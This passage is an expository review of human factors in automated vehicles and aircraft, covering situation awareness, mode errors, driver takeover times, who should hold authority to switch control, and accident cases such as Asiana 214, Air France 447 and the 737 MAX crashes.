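Their reply answers Flach's objection for laboratory experiments but does little to answer it for accident reports. Endsley and Kiris measured people's answers about the situation separately from the time they took to decide, so the two measurements could have disagreed, just as trust ratings could have disagreed with the use of the pasteuriser's controllers. In the experiment with the coloured boxes, the measures of awareness and recovery did disagree. The idea of lost awareness is not circular when measurements can contradict it in this way. An investigator who infers lost awareness from a crash has no second measurement, so Flach's objection still applies.

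*The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, a meta-analysis released by Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues in 2021, found that people with higher awareness scores performed better on average, but the association was modest and varied a great deal. Awareness is therefore related to performance, but the correlation is too weak for the two to be the same thing. The evidence also does not support treating awareness as the main thing that separates good operators from bad ones.

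Imprecise measurement will hide some of the link between awareness and performance. If the true correlation were 0.5 and the tests of each had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 is perfect, researchers would on average observe a correlation of only 0.3. Awareness may also matter little until something fails, and then matter a great deal. For traded control, the most useful studies would measure awareness just before a failure and test whether it predicts how well people take over, after accounting for skill and workload.

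### Modes and mode errors

The same input can have different effects in different modes. The psychologist Donald Norman uses the term "mode error" for an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current mode.

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Endsley lists it as a possible case of lost mode awareness, in which the crew set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees. The same knob controlled both, and the display showed "33" for the rate and "3.3" for the angle. At an approach speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree path means descending at about 880 feet per minute, so the crew would have been descending nearly four times as fast as they intended.

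Mode awareness is knowing which mode the automation is in and what it will do in that mode. A pilot may misread the mode label, or read it correctly but be wrong about what the automation will do.

Many modes also change without a direct command. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots' use of cockpit automation, described the problem in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). An autopilot may stop climbing and hold level when it reaches an altitude the crew entered half an hour earlier. It may also switch modes because the aircraft is getting too fast, or because a pilot has changed a setting on a connected system. On flight 447, the loss of reliable speed data triggered the change to a mode with fewer protections.

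A pilot who presses a button looks to see whether it had the expected effect, but he has no reason to look when the mode changes indirectly. The only sign may be a few letters on a display that he checks for other purposes. To work out what caused the change, he needs to know the rules that connect the modes, some of which he may have met only once, in a classroom. Endsley quotes pilots in this position asking "What is it doing now?" and "Why is it doing that?"

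### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the sea wall short of a runway at San Francisco, killing three of the 307 people on board. The NTSB's 2014 report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, shows how several actions that seemed reasonable put the plane in a mode that nobody in the cockpit noticed.

1. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still in training on the 777, with an instructor beside him. Five nautical miles from the runway, they were well above the normal path.

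2. At about 1,500 feet the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, hoping to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew have set. They had set 3,000 feet, ready for a climb if they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb.

3. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change, this put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to maintain speed, into a mode called HOLD. It was still on, but it no longer controlled the speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

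4. At 500 feet above the airport, the aircraft was only slightly above the correct path. Its speed was 137 knots, exactly the target. However, the engines were still idling, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon an approach in that state, and they continued.

5. The speed went on falling. The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not begin to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do it. Its speed fell to about 103 knots.

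The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would not let the speed drop too far. On the 777 that is usually true, because the autothrottle can engage by itself when the aircraft gets slow, but it does not do so in HOLD. A hidden link between the autothrottle and the flight directors might also have prevented the loss of speed. If both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have switched to a mode that maintains speed, but the instructor's flight director was still on.

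Someone who supervises automation can project how a situation will develop only as well as he can predict what the machine will do. If an experimenter had frozen the flight at 500 feet, the pilot flying could have correctly given his position, height and speed. Asked what the speed would be in 20 seconds, he would probably have said 137 knots, and he would have been wrong because he had misjudged what the autothrottle would do.

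That explains the first few seconds of the error better than the rest. The displays in front of both pilots showed the falling speed, and the pilots had soon lost track of the situation as well as the mode. The NTSB therefore included the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed in the probable cause, along with their handling of the descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control and the late decision to climb away. The contributing factors it listed included the crew's fatigue and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not described adequately.

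Better manuals and training can teach pilots about HOLD, but a pilot still has to remember the rule when it applies. The NTSB also asked the FAA to have specialists develop requirements for an alert that warns of low speed and thrust according to the phase of flight. It would warn a crew that the aircraft was getting too slow even if they did not know which mode had allowed it.

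## Taking over: how long it takes and how well it goes

The pilots of Asiana flight 214 were at the controls and could see the runway, and they still acted too late. A driver who has been reading while her car drives has more to do before she can act. Suppose the car is in the right-hand lane of a German motorway at 120 km/h when it detects a crash ahead and asks her to take over. She has to:

1. notice the request;
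2. look up at the road;
3. put down what she is holding, and get her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals;
4. work out what is ahead and whether anything is coming up in the next lane;
5. choose between braking and changing lanes;
6. brake or steer;
7. steady the car and go on driving normally.

The steps in taking over overlap. When drivers have only a few seconds, they typically look at the road within one second and touch the wheel within two, often before checking a mirror. Hands on the wheel are therefore weak evidence that a driver is ready.

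Most researchers measure takeover time from the request, or from the hazard if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate input (step 6). A common criterion for this input is turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal through 10 per cent of its travel.

Returning to normal driving takes much longer than physically taking over. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues studied 20 drivers in a large motion simulator at the University of Iowa. The drivers answered trivia questions on a tablet, with a $15 bonus promised for a good score, until the car asked them to take over 5, 10 or 30 seconds before an event such as roadworks. After physically taking over, they needed another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal driving. At 120 km/h, a car covers 500 to 833 metres in that time.

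*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some participants pressed the brake and then did nothing else to avoid a collision. A researcher who measured only takeover time would have recorded a prompt response for them.

### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation describes differences between experimental conditions, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how many drivers in any one condition would take longer than, say, five seconds.

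The table gives the main differences Zhang and colleagues found between conditions within the same experiment. Rows with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task* | 1.19 s slower |
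| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request by sound or vibration, instead of only a visual one* | 1.41 s faster |

Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70.

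Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model in which each condition multiplies the takeover time. The estimate is 2.15 seconds for a driver who is looking at a mounted screen when an audible, urgent request comes, with no other traffic to consider. Holding the device multiplies this by 1.26, and allowing for other road users multiplies it by 1.20. With both, the estimate is 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds. If the situation is not urgent, a further factor of 1.59 brings it to about 5.2 seconds.

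Urgency matters so much because people use the time they have. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after an average of 0.87 seconds. In another, the car gave a 60-second countdown and drivers took over after an average of 19.8 seconds. Those drivers were probably in no hurry, so their average is a poor measure of how fast they could have acted.

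### Five seconds, seven seconds and no hurry

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) set the pattern for most later experiments. Thirty-two BMW employees rode in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h while they worked on a distracting visual task, half of them on a handheld tablet. The experimenters had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request. After about 15 minutes, the vehicle in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing a crash ahead, and the car prompted the driver to take over. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would reach the crash, and half had 7. Another group encountered the same crash while driving manually.

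Drivers who braked did so after an average of 2.06 seconds when they had 5 seconds to take over, and 3.10 seconds when they had 7. They therefore spent about half of the extra two seconds deciding and left the rest for the manoeuvre. With 5 seconds, three drivers either stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

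Gold and colleagues judged the quality of each takeover partly by how violently the car braked or swerved. Peak acceleration averaged 6.8 m/s² with 5 seconds' warning and 5.7 m/s² with 7, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² for people driving by hand. The difference between the two automated groups could easily be due to chance. The difference from manual driving was clearer, although only 13 manual drivers remained in the analysis. The manual drivers had also been watching the road instead of doing the distracting task, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from that of distraction.

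Many real takeovers will be less urgent, such as resuming control before a motorway exit. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers switch to and from automation in a simulator with no hazard ahead, sometimes while reading a newspaper. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so even the slowest driver had reason to expect one. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report that the median unhurried takeover took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than urgent takeovers in earlier research, depending on what the driver was doing.

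The wording and timing of a request can make an even larger difference. Schwarz and colleagues cite a test-track study in which drivers responded to a single urgent alert in 2.3 seconds on average. When the alert built up through four stages, beginning with an instruction to prepare for manual control, they took 17 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton warn against using results from emergencies to decide how much notice drivers get before routine handovers, because a driver who is rushed for no reason may brake or swerve and endanger people nearby.

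### Participants who expect a takeover

Published takeover times are probably too short, because people who volunteer for an automated driving experiment can guess that the automation will stop at some point. A commuter who has gone three months without a takeover request is less likely to expect one. In the comparisons above, drivers were about a second faster the second time, and 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people under more than one condition. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, add that the typical participant drove for only 36 minutes, which leaves little time to become drowsy or bored.

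The usual way of calculating averages adds to this bias. Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, so researchers leave them out of the average.

Simulators can also make takeover times too long, because a participant who knows he can't be hurt may respond less urgently than on a real road. Takeovers averaged 1.14 seconds in records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, well below the 2.72 seconds from the experiments. But test vehicles usually carry trained drivers whose job is to watch the road, so the shorter average is a poor guide to how quickly someone who has been watching a film would take over. For ordinary drivers of Level 3 cars, the biases towards short times seem larger than the bias towards long ones, and they matter most for the slowest drivers. The direction of an effect, such as the delay from holding a device, is more likely to carry over to the road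 than its size in seconds.

De Winter, who co-wrote the 129-experiment analysis, and his colleagues also suspect that researchers often choose time budgets of 5 to 7 seconds because they are convenient. With less time, many participants would crash, and with more, their responses would vary too much to compare easily. They argue that older research on braking had already shown much of what these experiments found. That criticism is fair for reaction times but weaker for work on the period after the first input, when a driver who has been out of the loop has to rebuild her picture of the traffic.

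### Working out a time budget

At 120 km/h, a car travels 333 metres in 10 seconds. If the car cannot slow down or avoid an obstacle itself, it has to detect the obstacle from that far away to give the driver 10 seconds' warning. Seven seconds' warning requires 233 metres, and de Winter and colleagues doubt that a car's sensors can reliably detect obstacles at that distance. At the same speed, the car would travel 857 metres before the slowest driver in the unhurried experiment began to take over.

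If the sensors reliably recognise a stationary obstacle at 200 metres, the driver has 6 seconds' warning at 120 km/h and 12 seconds' at 60 km/h. To allow 25.7 seconds, the car could travel no faster than 28 km/h.

The mean takeover time is a poor guide to how many drivers are late, because takeover times have a long tail. This is true even though the mean is under three seconds and almost nobody needs 25.7 seconds. Suppose that the median is 3 seconds and that the times follow a log-normal curve, which has such a tail, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The mean is then 3.4 seconds. Suppose also that a driver needs 3 seconds after the first input to get round the obstacle.

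| Time budget | Distance at 120 km/h | Drivers who have not yet acted | Drivers who act too late to get round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 s (the mean) | 113 m | 40% | almost all |
| 5 s | 167 m | 15% | 79% |
| 7 s | 233 m | 4.5% | 28% |
| 10 s | 333 m | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| 15 s | 500 m | 0.06% | 0.3% |

The table overstates the failures at short budgets, because real drivers hurry when they see an emergency. But even in the last row, about 3 drivers in 1,000 take over too late, and a large fleet would produce many takeover requests. Zhang and colleagues warn against deriving a safe budget from their averages, because crashes may come from extreme cases such as a driver who is asleep. They also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time rose together across conditions, with a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to delay the slowest drivers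 even more.

A car travelling at 120 km/h and braking at a moderate 4 m/s² stops in 139 metres. If it can detect a blocked lane 233 metres away, it has ample room to stop by itself, and de Winter and colleagues see no reason to give the task to a distracted person instead. A takeover request makes more sense when the automation's limit is known well in advance. Maps can show an exit or long-term roadworks early enough for a time budget of 20 seconds or more.

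*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), the most recent synthesis, reviews 100 articles and argues against a single time budget for all takeovers. It proposes that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current situation, then add a buffer. According to the review, outcomes improve as the budget rises above the time the driver needs, but get worse again when it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who receives a request long before any visible reason for it may treat it as a false alarm. The review describes this pattern only qualitatively and does not say which budget is best. An adaptive budget is also limited by how early the sensors can detect a problem. If the car predicts that the driver will take over too slowly to handle an unexpected obstacle, it can only drive more slowly or deal with the obstacle itself.

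### When no request comes

All these time budgets depend on the automation detecting its own limit. In a silent failure, it misses the limit and continues without warning. For the person in the driver's seat, the crashes at Williston and Tempe were silent failures, because neither car gave a useful request to take over.

A silent failure changes the first step of a takeover most. The driver has to detect a problem in the road or in the car's behaviour, which she can only do if she is looking. She also has to decide that the automation will not deal with it. If she sees a lorry ahead, she may reasonably wait for the car to brake, as it has every other time, but each second she waits leaves her less time to act, and she doesn't know how much time she has.

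Researchers have run too few experiments on takeovers without a request. Participants received a request in 93 per cent of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected. In practice, people often have to act first. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of 159,840 occasions on which automated test cars in the United States returned to manual control, and the human initiated the change in three-quarters of them.

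When researchers varied the takeover request within the same experiment, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster on average with a request than without one. Across all experiments, the mean takeover time was shorter without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds), which can make silent failures look easier. But most experiments without requests used Level 2 automation, where participants were supposed to be watching the road.

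### Air France flight 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 heard an alarm when the autopilot disconnected, but they had no time budget because they had to fly the aircraft themselves from that moment. The BEA's final report reconstructs in detail what followed.

| Time | What the crew could see or hear | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The displayed speed drops, and a stall warning soon sounds briefly. | The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
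| 2:10:16 | The speeds are unreliable, and the flight controls have lost some protections. | The other pilot calls out both facts. Neither pilot starts the procedure for unreliable airspeed. |
| 2:10:27 onwards | The altimeter shows a rapid climb. | The other pilot says to go back down. The pilot flying lowers the nose, but not enough to descend. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. | The pilot flying applies full thrust and goes on pulling the nose up. Neither pilot mentions the warning. |
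| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning soon stops. | The three try to work out what is happening. |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning returns. | He does not keep the nose down for long enough to recover. |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends. | |

This was a fast takeover by the measure used in driving experiments, because the pilot flying made his first input within a couple of seconds. The crew noticed that they had lost the speed readings, but they did not connect this with the procedure they needed, and they never identified the stall. The takeover failed at the fourth step, understanding, and the crew never reached the seventh.

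The stall warning made it harder for the crew to understand what was happening. The aircraft's computers rejected readings from the angle-of-attack sensors when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning came back. A crew who did not know this rule could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

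The pilots were already in their seats, with no book or tablet to put down, and they had more than four minutes before impact. A longer time budget helps a driver who needs to look around, but it helps much less when the person misunderstands what he sees.

### What the rules require of Level 3 cars

UN Regulation 157 sets international requirements for systems that automatically keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It first limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

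For a planned event such as an exit, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver does not respond. For an unplanned event, it must request a takeover as soon as it detects the need. The alert must escalate within 4 seconds. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and if the driver has not taken over, it begins slowing to a stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

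Ten seconds would be too short for some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers. Under these rules, however, a driver who responds late is in a car that is already slowing down, which is much safer than one whose automation has switched off. From 120 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² needs another 8 seconds to stop. It may stop in a motorway lane, where the traffic behind becomes the main danger, so the manoeuvre reduces the risk from drivers who are slow to take over but does not remove it.

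Some experimental systems allow more time. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* let its occupant recline and, on some drives, sleep. When the occupant had to take over, the car raised the backrest and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds, which is enough time to travel a kilometre at 120 km/h. A warning tone sounded every 5 seconds, then continuously for the last 5. If the occupant still did not respond, the car stopped.

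### Monitoring the driver

Regulation 157 also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is fit to respond to a takeover request. The car must detect at least two signs that she is available, such as open eyes or deliberate head movements, within the previous 30 seconds. If it cannot, it warns her, and after at most 15 seconds it must ask her to take over. These checks can establish that she is awake and in her seat, but not that she knows what the traffic is doing, which a Level 3 driver is not required to know.

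Level 2 cars need a monitoring system to keep the driver watching the road, and drivers adapt to it. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. Over more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, they triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They learned how the warnings were timed and responded quickly enough to stop them escalating. The warnings changed behaviour, but a driver who has learned to nudge the wheel when a message appears can go back to her phone a moment later. The study covered too few people, and only one make of car, to show how common this is, and a camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to get around than a sensor in the steering wheel.

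Drivers may fail to act even when they are watching the road. In a 2018 experiment, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the experimenters had explained the system's limits. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had seen it but had not understood that they needed to act.

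## Who has the authority to switch control

The 21 drivers who hit the obstacle on Volvo's test track were free to brake at any moment, but that did not prevent the crashes. A designer can respond by letting the automation take control without the human operator's permission. Many pilots and engineers object that the person responsible for the outcome should have final authority.

The dispute is easier to follow if four things are kept apart:

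- Ability to control is having the skill, information and time to do the task.
- Authority to control is being allowed to do it.
- Authority to change who controls is being allowed to take the task from the other party or hand it over. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, distinguishes this "allocation authority" from the level of automation.
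- Responsibility is having to answer for the outcome.

In a driving lesson, the learner has the authority to control the car but limited ability. The instructor has a second brake pedal, can take over at any time, and carries much of the responsibility. Automated systems often divide authority, ability, control and responsibility less sensibly. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports Pritchett's complaint that people can delegate authority to a machine but not responsibility for a safe outcome.

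Transfers of control differ in who starts them and in whether the other party can block them.

| Transfer | Who starts it | Can the other party block it? |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot disconnects the autopilot | Person, to take control | No |
| A driver switches on lane keeping | Person, to hand over control | Yes, the system may not engage if it cannot find lane markings |
| The autopilot disconnects, as on flight 447 | Machine, to hand over control | No |
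| A Level 3 car requests a takeover | Machine, to hand over control | Only briefly; if the driver does nothing, the car stops |
| A car brakes to avoid a collision | Machine, to take control | Usually, by steering or pressing the accelerator |
| Flight computers limit how steeply a pilot can bank | Machine, to take part of the control | Not on an Airbus in its normal mode, but yes on a Boeing 777 |

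### The argument for final human authority

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher who spent decades working with pilots, argued for "human-centred automation", in which the pilot stays in command. His argument has four steps.

1. Whoever is responsible for a flight must be in command of it.
2. The pilot is responsible.
3. Nobody is in command of a machine that he cannot overrule.
4. So the pilot must be able to overrule the machine at any time.

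The first premise is partly about fairness, since it is wrong to hold people accountable for what they could not prevent. Billings also supported it for a practical reason, which is that automation fails in ways its designers did not foresee, and people can reason about situations that nobody programmed it to handle. This practical reason applies only when the person has time to think.

The second premise is a matter of aviation law, which legislators can change. They could make the manufacturer legally responsible for whatever happens while the machine has control. Road law has traditionally put that responsibility on the driver. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to keep the vehicle under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) point out in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that if the human must always be in control, a car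 is not allowed to brake by itself.

Automatic emergency braking gives reason to doubt the third premise. Many cars let the driver cancel the braking, but this right does little to protect a distracted driver, who has no time to judge whether to use it in the second before a crash. It matters more when the car brakes for a hazard that isn't there.

If only the pilot has the authority to switch control, nobody is flying the aircraft when the pilot passes out. Some combat aircraft have an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which first warns the pilot to pull up. It takes control and flies the recovery only if the pilot does not respond. In 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had passed out in an F-16 over Arizona.

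A defender of Billings can reply that the pilot remained in command because he had accepted the system before take-off. Inagaki (2005) similarly proposes in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that automation may take life-saving action without an order if the operator approved such action beforehand. This is a reasonable way to reconcile command with automatic rescue, but it replaces the power to overrule the machine at any time with consent given in advance. Accepting it therefore means giving up the conclusion as Billings's supporters usually state it.

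People can also use their final authority badly. On 1 July 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany, killing 71 people. Each had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which coordinates its advice with the system in the other aircraft. One crew descended as TCAS advised. TCAS advised the other crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. TCAS only advises, so the second crew kept full control of their aircraft. The collision happened because they used that control to descend, when the advice to the first crew depended on the second crew climbing.

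### Inagaki's rejected take-off

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, argues that authority should move between person and machine according to the situation. His main example is an engine failure during the take-off run. Below a speed called V1, the crew should stop. From V1 onwards, they should take off and make an emergency landing. Aviation Week's *V1* objects to the common name "decision speed" because the pilot must have begun to act by then.

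According to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003), the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure, and the alert itself may be false. Inagaki built a probability model that accounts for these errors and for pilots who cannot decide whether to believe the alert. He then compared the expected loss after an alert when the pilot decides with that when the computer decides.

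The best choice of who has authority changes as the aircraft accelerates. The pilot should have it far below V1, and the computer should have it close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

An alternative is to help the pilot decide faster. The usual "Engine failure" message calls for opposite actions before and after V1, so he must also consider the speed before he knows what to do. In *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found experimentally that a display reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better. However, Inagaki reports that in experiments by the same three researchers, improving the display alone produced less accurate results than letting authority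 pass between people and the computer.

Inagaki proves his result only within a model. The general conclusion needs only modest assumptions, chiefly that pilots sometimes hesitate and that a computer acts faster. The aircraft speed at which authority should switch is much less certain, because it depends on error rates and losses for rare events. The design would also add another opportunity for mode error, because the crew would have to know at every moment of the run whether the computer could stop the aircraft without them.

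### Warning the driver or braking for her

Inagaki and Sheridan apply similar reasoning to a car whose driver has not reacted to sudden braking ahead. Automatic braking prevents the crash if the computer detects both the danger and the driver's failure to brake. A warning prevents it only if the driver also responds in time. Suppose the computer detects the danger 95 per cent of the time and the failure to brake 99 per cent of the time, and that 70 per cent of drivers respond to a warning in time. Automatic braking then prevents 94 per cent of crashes (0.95 × 0.99), and a warning prevents 66 per cent (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70).

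Automatic braking can never prevent fewer of these crashes than a warning, but its mistakes are worse. A false warning annoys the driver, whereas braking hard on a clear road may cause the car behind to hit her. The better choice therefore depends on how many alarms are true and how many drivers respond in time. If a fraction *q* of alarms are true, a fraction *r* of drivers respond in time, a crash costs *C* and an unnecessary braking costs *F*, the car should brake when

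*q*(1 − *r*)*C* > (1 − *q*)*F*

The table assumes that a crash is 20 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, that braking always prevents the crash, and that false warnings cause no loss. Losses are totals for 100 alarms, where braking unnecessarily once counts as 1.

| True alarms, out of 100 | Drivers who respond in time | Loss if the car only warns | Loss if the car brakes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
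| 50 | 90% | 100 | 50 | Brake |
| 20 | 90% | 40 | 80 | Warn |
| 20 | 30% | 280 | 80 | Brake |
| 2 | 30% | 28 | 98 | Warn |

From the second row to the third, drivers have less time, and the machine should take over the decision. From the third to the fourth, the alarm becomes less reliable, and the decision should go back to the driver, even though most drivers will respond too late. A computer that waits for more sensor data will raise fewer false alarms but leave a person less time to respond, so waiting can make automatic braking better and a warning worse.

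Workload matters as well as time and false alarms. Inagaki describes a 2001 computer simulation by Furukawa and colleagues of the procedure for a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant. The operators finished soonest when the automation gave them a limited time to veto each action, which is level 6 on Sheridan's scale. Their workload was lowest at level 7, where the automation acted and then told them. A designer has to decide whether speed or workload matters more before asking who should have authority.

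### Limits a pilot can and cannot override

Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, bank and load, and prevents it from stalling. On an Airbus with electronic flight controls in their normal mode, the limits are hard. The computers will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or load it beyond 2.5 times gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. On a Boeing 777, the limits are soft. The controls get heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by applying more force.

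With hard limits, a pilot who sees a mountain ahead can immediately pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Supporters of soft limits reply that a pilot may need to exceed those limits in an emergency. When the 747 with the failing engine fell towards the Pacific in 1985, the crew's recovery subjected it to about five times the force of gravity. The aircraft was damaged but landed safely. Nobody knows whether a hard limit would have caused it to crash, and protection might have stopped it from rolling over before it fell.

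Hard limits are most dangerous when the data behind them are wrong. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 cruising off Western Australia twice pitched down sharply without a command from the crew. One of its three air data units had sent false readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow, and the flight computers responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling. More than 100 people were injured. The pilots could see that the aircraft was flying normally, but for a short time they could not raise its nose.

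Inagaki and Sheridan compare hard and soft protection in a car whose driver starts to change lanes into the path of a faster vehicle. Under hard protection, the car ignores the steering input. Under soft protection, the wheel stiffens, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. Hard protection prevents the most crashes because it works even if the driver keeps trying to change lanes. But if the computer is mistaken, hard protection blocks a safe lane change, while soft protection only makes the wheel harder to turn.

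In simulator experiments that Inagaki and colleagues published in 2007 and 2008, participants readily accepted a car that braked when they had failed to. They were less willing to accept one that would not let them change lanes, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did and the experimenters had designed the computer to make no mistakes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have left undone, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Real systems do make mistakes, so drivers may resist being blocked even more on the road.

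### China Airlines flight 140

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the last 100 seconds in its 1996 report.

1. At about 1,000 feet, the first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered the lever that commands a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. The captain noticed and told him to cancel it.
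2. The crew engaged the autopilot without cancelling the go-around, so it began trying to climb.
3. The first officer pushed the control column forward to descend. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole horizontal tail, the stabiliser, almost to its nose-up limit.
4. The crew disconnected the autopilot about 30 seconds after engaging it, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. An automatic protection against stalling then added thrust, which raised the nose further.
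5. The captain took over, could not get the nose down and decided to abandon the landing. The nose rose past 50 degrees, and the aircraft stalled.

Inagaki describes the crew and autopilot as two controllers with opposite goals. The autopilot countered the first officer's push as if it were a disturbance such as a gust of wind. When he felt the aircraft resist, he pushed harder, and the autopilot corrected more strongly.

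The crew had the authority to disconnect the autopilot at any time. On many airliners a firm push on the control column would have done this, but on this A300 it did not work in go-around mode. Airbus had recommended a modification in 1993 so that a push would disconnect the autopilot in that mode, but China Airlines had not yet fitted it to this aircraft. The crew also had no direct warning that the stabiliser was far out of position. They made serious errors, but because of the design, their natural attempt to take control helped cause the accident.

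### The 737 MAX accidents

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose when the angle between the wings and the airflow became too large. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it used one sensor at a time. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

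On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. According to the 2019 report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, a replacement angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automatic trim system, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop automatic nose-down trim by pulling back on the column, but this did not stop MCAS.

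Two switches in the cockpit would have stopped MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches, and completed their flight with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit. The Lion Air crew therefore had the final authority that Billings demanded, but to use it they had to recognise, amid false alarms about speed and altitude, that the stabiliser was the problem.

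The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had more information than the first crew, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. On 10 March 2019 their aircraft's left sensor failed soon after take-off, and MCAS lowered the nose. The crew used the two switches, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim they needed to undo its effects. They then had to turn a wheel by hand, but could not move it at the aircraft's high speed. They appear to have restored the power, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died.

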